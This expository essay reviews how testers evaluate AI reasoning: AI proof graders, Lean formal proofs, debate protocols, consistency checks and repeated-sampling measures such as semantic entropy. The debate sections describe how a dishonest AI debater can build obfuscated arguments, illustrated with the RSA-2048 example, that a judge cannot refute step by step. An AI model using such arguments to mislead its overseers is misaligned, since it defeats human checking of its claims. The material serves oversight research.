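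Even with a reference solution and the marking scheme, no AI model reached 0.70, a minimum that some educational testers use for automated scoring. Without them, the best result was 0.53. Of four models examined more closely, three gave the damaged proofs too many marks even with the reference and scheme. On average, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave 1.35 marks too many, Qwen3.5-27B 1.73 and Kimi K2.5 2.24, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. Taking the most common mark from 16 attempts hardly changed these errors.

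Grading worked better when the model wrote a justification for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then rated how fair each justification was, returning more often to the promising ones. Compared with taking the most common mark from 16 ordinary attempts, this raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen. But the method needs a reference solution, so it can't help with a theorem that nobody has proved.

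All seven of the study's measures compare marks, so a grader that deducts two points for the wrong reason scores as well as one that finds the planted error. The measures are therefore a lenient test of whether the graders understood the proofs. Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors. The AI graders' agreement with the correct marks was 0.07 higher on those proofs than on proofs where people had planted the errors, which suggests that relying on AI-planted errors would slightly overrate the graders.

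### Elaborate frameworks with a missing step

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, used annotated errors instead. Experts marked 435 proofs that three AI models had written for 145 competition problems. The team then tested many automatic graders. The best, ProofGrader, gives OpenAI's o3 model a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times, and combines the marks.

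ProofGrader's scores were off by 0.93 marks on average. They were more than one mark too high on 10.8 percent of proofs and more than one mark too low on 12.2 percent. The researchers read 50 proofs that it had badly misgraded and found that it often gave too much credit for structure and technical vocabulary.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro used an elaborate "height function" argument for a problem from the 2023 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad. The argument worked only if certain paths never crossed and the ordering it constructed was consistent. The proof verified neither condition, but ProofGrader gave credit for the overall design. In another case, o3's solution closely followed the marking scheme's layout but depended on a false central claim. A third proof, by DeepSeek-R1, assumed that a function was never negative, although direct counterexamples exist. ProofGrader treated this as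 a missing justification and gave partial credit, even though the false assumption invalidated the whole proof.

These errors are hard for a reader to notice because most of what is on the page is right. A step-by-step check would have to list "the paths never cross" as a claim that later steps rely on, because an entailment model can assess only listed claims. So someone has to notice the unstated claim before the check can show that it is unsupported.

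Some of ProofGrader's harsh marks show how step-by-step checking can produce false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, abandoned them, and then wrote a valid proof. ProofGrader penalised the abandoned attempt even though the final proof didn't use it. In a geometry solution with a mislabelled point, it treated every later statement about angles and lines as unproven. A human marker would probably correct the label and read on. Discarding everything after an error makes sense only if the later steps depend on it.

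Splitting the grader's work into steps didn't always help. When the model had to say whether a proof was correct and list its key errors before giving a mark, the average grading error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 for o4-mini but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3.

Without the reference solution and marking scheme, a single run of o3 gave 0.92 marks too many on average. With them, its marks were neither too high nor too low overall. The extra marks went mainly to weak proofs. Where experts had given 0 to 2 marks, the unaided grader gave 1.7 too many. That is worrying for anyone using an AI judge on new questions, which don't come with a marking scheme. Even the aided results may overstate the grader's accuracy, because the experts could choose to see an AI-generated judgment while they marked. Newer models have since overtaken both o3 and the models whose proofs it graded, but the olympiad study used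 newer models and found similar over-marking.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A person or an AI system can also translate an argument into Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Lean comes with a program that checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Tone and layout don't affect the result, and a proof with a gap fails the check. Someone translating the height-function argument would have to prove that the paths never cross before Lean would accept any step that relied on that fact.

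Lean checks a proof only against the statement written in its language, which may not be the statement the writer meant. In 2022, a reader noticed a typo in a problem from OpenAI's collection of formal mathematics: a line gave the formula for a function *f* when it should have given it for *g*. Polu (2022) agreed on the Lean community's chat that the mistake made the problem much easier, but noted that the proof was still valid for the statement as written. He explained that student contractors had translated the problems and could make mistakes.

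A person has to read the formal statement, along with the definitions it uses, and decide whether it matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. This usually takes much less work than reading the proof, but Lean can't do it for them. The reader also has to check the assumptions. If two of them contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

The drug argument would pass or fail depending on the translation. A careless translator could leave "significant" undefined and assume that every halving is significant and that every significant treatment meets the standard. Lean would then accept the conclusion. A careful translator would define "significant" as having a less than 5 percent probability of arising by chance, and would have to prove from the patient numbers that the result meets this definition, which is impossible because the probability is 50 percent. Lean could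 not check in either case whether the trial had taken place.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI tested formal checking on a large scale in 2026. On 6 October, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof. An earlier and much smaller OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had a Lean certificate for every result.

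OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Because the error propagated between whole papers, a referee who read one of the dependent papers and trusted the construction might have found nothing wrong.

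OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. With the withdrawals, that makes 17 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent of the release. This percentage isn't an error rate, because citation problems don't make a theorem false and reviewers need far more time to read so many papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

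The papers are hard to read, even for specialists. Infobae quotes one mathematician who called some of the texts "AI slop" and reports that another specialist couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Since the writing doesn't make these proofs persuasive, people who accept them may be relying on the author's record or on the fact that nobody has found a mistake. The lack of known mistakes is weak evidence when few people have managed to read the proofs.

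A Lean proof can help with an unreadable paper if the two match. They apparently don't in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge that found the mismatch. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean hasn't checked the one that mathematicians would learn from the paper.

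### When nobody can find the bad step

In late October, OpenAI announced another result, about the Yang–Mills theory used in physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee decided whether it was convincing. Nobody can read a proof that long quickly, so it would help if a judge could check a few well-chosen steps and trust the rest, perhaps with a second AI system pointing out the weakest ones.

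Checking an argument one step at a time may not work, as Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update*. They tested debate, in which two sides defend different answers in front of a judge, and found that a dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, so at least one step must be bad, but neither knows which.

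Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know that it is the product of smaller numbers, because there are quick ways to show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But nobody has published the factors. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* of a suitable size and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than *X*.
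3. So it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, and no publicly known method can factor a number this large. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater can split each range into smaller ones, and almost every claim about these is true. If one claim in a million is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

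The honest debater's own argument consists of a test that shows the number isn't prime and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it contains an error but can't point to one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that an error in a proof about a simple test should be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find an error is better evidence that there isn't one. They were more worried by physics questions, on which they built misleading arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. They picked a claim that would probably be true if the desired answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, then argued for that claim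 in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, a wrong answer would probably have many false claims supporting it, but the debater wouldn't know which ones. The examples show that people can build such arguments, but not how often AI systems would.

Scoring every step doesn't solve the problem if the judge is never quite sure. Suppose an honest argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and the judge gives each one a 99 percent chance of being right. If the chances are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37 percent chance. A judge who rejects it will reject many other long, sound arguments, while one who overlooks doubts of 1 percent will accept obfuscated ones. Lean avoids this problem because every claim must be proved, and the dishonest debater can't prove that RSA-2048 has no factors. But few arguments about icebergs or drug trials can be translated entirely into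 Lean.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules for debate. In ordinary recursive debate, one side breaks a question into smaller ones and answers them, and the other side has to pick an answer to challenge. If only one answer in 1,000 is wrong and it is too hard to find, the challenger will almost certainly pick a correct answer and lose.

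Under the new rules, the first side, the prover, still breaks up the question. The second side, the estimator, gives each answer a probability of being right and doesn't have to find the wrong one. The estimator could give every answer 99.9 percent. Across 1,000 answers, that adds up to one expected error, which is enough to reject a conclusion that needs all of them to be right. The prover can challenge a probability, but a prover who doesn't know where the error is has no better estimate to offer. In the paper's terms, the estimator's probabilities are computationally indistinguishable from the truth, meaning that no one with realistic computing power could tell the difference. The difficulty of finding the error protected the dishonest argument under the old rules, but now it prevents the prover from defending that argument.

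The result is a mathematical proof about idealised debaters, not an experiment with AI systems. It assumes that the two sides have comparable computing power and that training leads both to play well. It also assumes that an honest prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The RSA-2048 argument isn't stable, because tiny doubts about each range can overturn it. Some true conclusions may have only unstable arguments, and in those cases the method doesn't guarantee that the honest side will win.

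## Asking equivalent and related questions

A tester who can't find the bad step in an argument can question the AI system that wrote it. If the system says that a drug works, but says that it doesn't when the question is reworded, the tester knows that one of the answers is wrong, even without knowing whether the drug works.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester looks for questions whose true answers must be related. For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage. A model that gave Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 tournament should therefore have given it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If the model gave less, at least one of its forecasts was wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

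The tester needs a relation *P* between questions *x*₁, …, *xₙ* that guarantees a relation *Q* between their true answers. If *P* holds but the model's answers *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*xₙ*) don't satisfy *Q*, at least one of those answers is false.

Fluri and his co-authors tried this on chess, because the best programs play far better than anyone who might judge their moves. Leela Chess Zero scores a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and found that Leela's scores for equivalent versions differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1 percent of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. In a position from a real game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68 percent to zero after Black played the move it had recommended,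 an inconsistency that even a beginner can see.

A program that searched for troublesome positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did. A system that passes a random set of questions may therefore still contradict itself on others.

### Rewrites that keep or reverse the answer

Most of the rewrites in this table, and the example about rain, come from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026).

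| Change | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | If it is raining, the street is wet. It is raining. Is the street wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the street isn't wet, it isn't raining. It is raining. Is the street wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | If it is raining, the street is wet. It is raining. Is it false that the street isn't wet? | Yes |
| Renamed terms | If A is true, then B is true. A is true. Is B true? | Yes |
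| Negation | If it is raining, the street is wet. It is raining. Is the street dry? | No |

The contrapositive of "if *p* then *q*" is "if not *q* then not *p*". The two are equivalent because both rule out only the case where *p* is true and *q* is false. The converse, "if *q* then *p*", is a different claim. For example, rain wets the street, but a sprinkler can too, so a wet street doesn't mean it rained. A tester who mistakes the converse for the contrapositive will wrongly mark a model as inconsistent when it accepts the original statement and rejects the converse.

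Negating a question changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no", but leaves "cannot be determined" unchanged, because premises that don't settle whether the street is wet don't settle whether it is dry either. Negated questions also help detect a model that always answers "yes".

### Five versions of each question

Gu and Chen built CRTBench, a test with 350 families of five questions. Each family has a base question and four rewrites, and the model must answer each question "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are right.

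This standard is strict, since a model that answers 95 percent of questions correctly, with independent errors, will get all five right in only about 77 percent of families (0.95⁵). The last column below shows what each model would score if it were as accurate on all five questions as on the base question and its errors were independent.

| Model | Base questions right | All five right | All five right, if errors were independent |
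|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 85.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.2% |

Only GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4, both without extra reasoning, scored lower than this calculation predicts. For them, rewording clearly made the questions harder. The other models did better than predicted, so their errors were probably concentrated in a few families. Their family scores are lower than their base scores, but a gap that size could arise even if rewording didn't affect difficulty.

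GPT-5.4-mini mostly had trouble with rewrites that changed a question's logical form. It answered both the base question and the rewrite correctly in 98.7 percent of families when the rewrite only put the sentence in the passive voice, but in 84.6 percent for double negation and 72.4 percent for the contrapositive. The labels are a little loose, though. One question labeled "contrapositive" is whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, which is closer to a double negation.

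The family score measures accuracy as well as consistency. A model that gave five consistent but wrong answers would fail the family, so the tester needs an answer key. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's failures involve contradictions, because in 38.6 percent of families it got the base question right and at least one rewrite wrong.

The difficulty of such a test depends on its questions. *LogiConBench*, a newer test set that generates its own logic problems, reports that leading models had already exceeded 95 percent accuracy on earlier tests of logical consistency.

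### A dispute about "all" and "some"

The oddest result in CRTBench is that GPT-5.4 did worse on quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") when it reasoned more. It got all five questions right in 92 percent of the quantifier families without extra reasoning, but in only 20 percent with high reasoning. In the high-reasoning setting, it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. All 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key, and it made no other mistakes in this category.

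Gu and Chen regard this as excessive caution, but "cannot be determined" is sometimes the right answer. Suppose a question states that all A are B and asks whether some A are B. In traditional logic, the answer is yes, because "all A are B" implies that there is at least one A. In modern logic, the same sentence means only that nothing is an A without being a B, which is true even if there are no A's. For example, "all trespassers will be fined" can be true of a field that nobody ever enters, so it doesn't follow that anyone will be fined. A "yes" in the answer key would depend on the assumption that some A exists.

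Gu and Chen don't print any of the quantifier questions and promise to release the data only once a publisher accepts the paper, so it is unclear whether their answer key makes this assumption. They describe the questions as "valid universal/existential inferences", which would fit questions that move from "all" to "some" but doesn't establish that the set included any.

The answers are mixed evidence that about half the families shared a disputed assumption. GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions, 26 of the negated ones and 26 of those that reworded the quantifier, which fits that explanation. But it gave the same answer to 38 of the doubly negated questions and only 5 of the contrapositives. The contrapositive of "all A are B" doesn't establish that any A exists, so if the disputed assumption were the whole explanation, the model should have answered "cannot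 be determined" there too, unless those versions weren't equivalent to the base questions.

Until other researchers can read the questions, the fall from 92 to 20 percent is weak evidence that reasoning made the model worse at logic. Outside the quantifier families, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning got all five questions right in 97.7 percent of families, compared with 85.7 percent without it.

### Comparing answers without an answer key

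*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with each other, so it needs no answer key. The model labels a conclusion true, false or unknown based on a set of premises, then does the same for an equivalent version of the problem. Different labels count as a violation.

The rewriting happens in formal logic, and a language model then translates the result back into English. This helps avoid accidental changes of meaning. If an editor replaces "car" with "vehicle" in "my car has four wheels", the sentence may look similar but no longer supports the conclusion "I own a car". A model that changes its answer from "true" to "unknown" after that edit has reasoned correctly.

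Zhou's team tested six models on 3,091 pairs, using 20 types of rewrite. The models gave contradictory answers on 20.8 percent (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) to 29.4 percent (DeepSeek Reasoner) of pairs. Reordering, repeating or otherwise rearranging premises caused the fewest contradictions, at 16.3 percent on average. The rate for renaming terms was 33.1 percent. In one case, a model accepted a conclusion about a text-summarisation program, then labelled it unknown when abstract symbols replaced the descriptive words. It may have relied on background information about such programs instead of the premises. The rate for changing the conclusion, such as by adding "or five times five equals one", was 33.8 percent.

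To estimate false alarms, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check 360 of the reported violations for rewrites that changed the meaning. People then reviewed the 54 it flagged. The audit found five false alarms, or about 1.4 percent of the 360. Four came from rewrites that changed the meaning, and one from an answer that the software had misread. The true rate could be higher, because people did not review any faulty rewrites that GPT-5.4 missed.

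Misses were much more common. The original logic problems did have answer keys, which Zhou's team used afterwards to find pairs in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. These are the results for DeepSeek Reasoner with three different prompts:

| Prompt | Right both times | Contradictory | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% | 20.7% | 29.4% |
| Told to reason step by step | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |
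| Step-by-step reasoning with worked examples | 69.8% | 20.5% | 9.8% |

With the first prompt, half of the pairs contained at least one wrong answer, and the check missed 59 percent of those. With the other two prompts, it missed about 32 percent.

Counting only contradictions would also be misleading about the second prompt, which told the model to reason step by step. Contradictions rose from 20.7 to 29.4 percent with that prompt, but the model also got more pairs right. It contradicted itself less with the first prompt partly because it repeated more of its mistakes.

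### Rewording theorems

In *FormInv* (2026), Thomas and Thomas applied a similar check to mathematics. They took true theorems from the library of Lean, the proof-checking language described earlier, and asked nine models whether various wordings of each were true or false.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that, for every real number *x*, the square root of *x* is greater than or equal to zero, but then denied that zero is less than or equal to the square root of *x*. These statements express the same inequality, so a consistent model would accept both or reject both. One could reject both because negative numbers have no real square root, or accept both under Lean's convention, which gives every real number a square root.

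Family scores magnify small differences in accuracy. The researchers estimated that this effect alone would have produced a 40-point spread between the best and worst models, more than the 32 points observed. They therefore looked only at the 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 changed its answer on at least one valid rewording for 4.7 percent of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9 percent. On a larger set, with 84 such theorems, the figures were 9.5 and 41.7 percent.

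This measure is also strict, because a model fails on a theorem if it gets even one of about six rewordings wrong. A model that got each rewording wrong 9 percent of the time, independently, would fail on 43 percent of theorems, so Haiku's result doesn't mean that it got 42 percent of the rewordings wrong. The result also wasn't mainly due to random variation, since most of the changes persisted when Thomas and Thomas asked each question eight times.

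They also wrote a false counterpart for each theorem, for instance by dropping a necessary condition. When the models had correctly judged a theorem true, at least one rewording changed the answer in 12.8 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet and 39.6 percent for Haiku. For false statements they had correctly rejected, the figures were 6.7 and 14.6 percent. Rewording was more likely to make these models reject a true statement than accept a false one. The original answer was right in all of these cases, so a tester would have been wrong to discard it because of the contradiction.

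### Rewrites that change the question

If a rewrite isn't equivalent, a model that notices the difference may look inconsistent. GPT-4o wrote the first set of rewordings for the theorems. People audited 15 that changed a connecting phrase, such as "if", and found that seven were wrong. One theorem was that if a number divides each of two others, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o's version was that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part. This is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. The test marked models wrong for correctly answering "false".

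Removing the seven faulty rewordings cut the failure rate for that type from 22 to 11 percent. Thomas and Thomas found an easy way to detect such errors by flagging any rewording where at least six of the nine models accept the original and reject the new version. This caught all seven. It works only when a faulty rewording leads most of the models to disagree with the answer key, so it would miss an error that most of them share. In a separate trial, several models accepted the claim that two sets are equal whenever their overlap is the whole of the first set. The claim is false because the overlap is also the whole of the first set when that set is only part of the second.

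Negation can be hard to get right even when people check every question by hand. In one CRTBench family, the base question states that all dogs are mammals and that a certain animal is a mammal, then asks whether it is necessarily a dog. The answer is no. The version meant to reverse the answer asks whether "we can rule out that this animal is a dog", but the answer is still no. Gu and Chen labelled this version correctly, but it isn't the negation of the base question. A tester who expected every "no" to become a "yes" would have wrongly flagged a model that answered both questions correctly.

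### Probabilities that should fit together

Many useful answers are probabilities, and the laws of probability provide more checks. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. If an AI system gives 0.70 to "this drug will win approval" and 0.45 to "this drug will not win approval", the total is 1.15, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

People usually show that this is a mistake by treating the probabilities as prices. A bettor who trusts the system pays 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the drug wins approval, and 45 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor spends $1.15, gets $1.00 back, and loses 15 cents either way. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would lose money by selling both tickets at those prices.

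*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten checks of this kind. Five appear below, each with invented numbers that fail it. P(B | A) means the probability of B if A is true.

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.70 and 0.45 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.50 for winning the World Cup, 0.40 for surviving the group stage |
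| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, and no more than P(A) or P(B) | 0.80 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.40 for both |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B \| A) = P(A and B) | 0.50 for A, 0.60 for B if A is true, 0.40 for both |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A \| B) P(B) + P(A \| not B) P(not B) | 0.80 for A if B is true, 0.30 if not, 0.50 for B, but 0.70 for A |

The rows for "and" and "conditional" can catch errors in a long argument. If an AI system is 80 percent confident of one premise and 70 percent confident of another, then to be consistent it must put the chance that both are true between 50 and 70 percent, however persuasive the whole argument is.

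Real forecasts are never perfectly consistent. A system may give a candidate a 48 percent chance once and 50 percent the next time, which is no reason to discard it. The researchers therefore measured the size of each inconsistency by the guaranteed profit of a trader who bets against the forecasts. For a claim forecast at *a* and its negation forecast at *b*, the measure is

*V* = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

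*V* is zero for consistent forecasts. It is about 0.01, which they took as the threshold for failure, for forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60, and about 0.024 for 0.70 and 0.45. Mistakes near 0 or 1 count for more: forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.10, as 0.50 and 0.60 do, but *V* is about 0.057. The trader's profit here comes from a particular kind of market and differs from the 15-cent loss above, where the bettor bought exactly one ticket of each kind.

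### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Fluri's team had already found in 2023 that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were poor at keeping forecasts consistent. For example, the models sometimes predicted a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one, although a record can only stand or improve. The later study examined whether such failures are related to accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that an AI system had written from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended but before the study, so the outcomes were known. They asked each forecaster the related questions separately. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster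 who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

Models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, but other checks gave little information. This may be partly because a forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten, including the negation check, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

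The correlation is across models of different ability, so it may show only that better models are better at both. The theorem study offers some support for this, since stability under rewording was about as strongly related to scores on a test of general facts (0.622) as to scores on a test of formal logic (0.625). With only nine models, neither result was statistically significant.

An attempt to improve forecasts by making them more consistent also failed. The researchers built a forecaster that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. It did better on the checks used for the adjustment but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. This makes sense, because it is easy to remove a contradiction without making the forecasts more accurate. Changing 0.70 and 0.45 to 0.63 and 0.37 removes the guaranteed loss, but both forecasts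 are still badly wrong if the drug has almost no chance of approval.

High consistency is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy when developers have trained or adjusted a system to be consistent. The earlier correlation came from models that were not adjusted this way.

### The drug argument under questioning

None of the simple rewrites exposes a problem in the drug-trial argument, because the AI system answers them all consistently. One premise is that treatments that produce a significant reduction meet the approval standard. The system agrees with the contrapositive, that a treatment that doesn't meet the standard hasn't produced a significant reduction. It answers no when asked whether this treatment fails the standard, and yes when asked whether it is false that the treatment fails the standard.

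Renaming the terms doesn't expose the equivocation either. If the tester replaces "significant" with "F" throughout, the argument becomes "this reduction is F, treatments with an F reduction meet the standard, so this treatment meets the standard". The system is right to accept this form, but F now stands for both meanings of "significant".

The tester can expose the conflict by asking a related question in a new conversation, where the system can't match its earlier answers. The tester asks, "Three patients in a trial fell ill. If the treatment did nothing, how likely is it that no more than one of them would be in the treated group?" If the system does the calculation correctly, it will answer 50 percent. The tester then asks whether the trial's result meets the standard of being unlikely to be due to chance. If the system answers yes, as its argument implies, it has contradicted itself.

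The tester needs some understanding of the argument to choose this question. They have to suspect that "significant" is used in two senses, or at least know that approval depends on chance. A program that generated only contrapositives and double negatives could produce hundreds of rewrites without producing a question about the number of patients.

The system's answers could also be consistent but wrong. It might treat a trial with 2,000 patients as large enough to rule out chance, and answer that a useless treatment would do this well only 3 percent of the time. Because all of its answers would agree, the tester would have to calculate the probability separately to find the mistake.

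## Comparing repeated answers to the same question

A tester can also ask an AI system exactly the same question several times. Language models choose each word partly at random, so the system may reason differently each time and reach different answers. If a question has one right answer and ten attempts produce nine different answers, at least eight of the attempts were wrong. If all ten attempts produce the same answer, that answer may still be wrong.

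### Majority voting

The idea behind this conclusion is that people can often solve a problem in several ways that all lead to the right answer, while different mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used it to improve models' accuracy. They had a model reason through a problem many times, ignored the reasoning, and kept the most common final answer. If the answers are *a*₁, …, *aₘ*, the method picks the answer *a* that maximises

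Σ*ᵢ* 1(*aᵢ* = *a*),

where 1(*aᵢ* = *a*) is 1 if attempt *i* gave that answer and 0 if it didn't. With 40 attempts per problem, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school mathematics from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, even if it is not a majority. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time. If the other 60 percent is spread evenly over six wrong answers, each appears only 10 percent of the time, and a vote over many answers will almost always pick the right one. But if a single wrong answer appears 45 percent of the time, the vote will almost always pick that one, and voting cuts the model's accuracy on this question from 40 percent to nearly zero.

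*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting does harm, using at least 64 answers from each of two small models to each of the 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single answer, voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the gains on other questions outweighed the losses. The questions were very hard for these models, and a stronger model's most common answer would probably be wrong on fewer of them.

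### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or letters, but two sentences can say the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model decides. The simpler version of their measure is

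*SE* = −Σ*c* *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*),

where *P*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. (The full version also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its words.)

For example, a tester could ask an AI system ten times how likely a useless treatment would be to do at least as well as the one in the drug trial, where one of the three ill patients had received the treatment. The answers might be:

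| Meaning | Possible wordings | Number of answers | Contribution to *SE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (right) | "One half", "4 in 8" | 6 | 0.31 |
| 12.5 percent (counts only the case with no treated patient ill) | "1 in 8", "an eighth" | 3 | 0.36 |
| 37.5 percent (counts only the cases with exactly one) | "3 in 8" | 1 | 0.23 |

The answer chosen by vote is 50 percent, and the semantic entropy is 0.90. The entropy would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. Comparing wordings instead of meanings would also give 2.30 for ten different phrasings of "50 percent".

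Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered KRAS G12D. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without that grouping.

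Strict grouping can cause false alarms. A model asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service answered "1998" on some attempts and "1 October 1998" on others. The method put these in different groups and so flagged a correct answer.

To apply this method to longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. A tester could do the same with the premises of an argument. But this checks each claim separately, so it would not detect a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises.

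### Self-consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked each model the same question once with randomness turned off and 15 more times with it on. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

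On a set of science questions, semantic entropy detected Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Across four models and two sets of questions, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

Much of this drop follows from the definition of self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among answers, and Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the model's answers all agreed. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so they can look less reliable than these errors, which is how a score falls below 0.5. The results for model size are more informative. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Comparing repeated answers therefore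 misses a larger share of a large model's errors, although large models make fewer errors overall.

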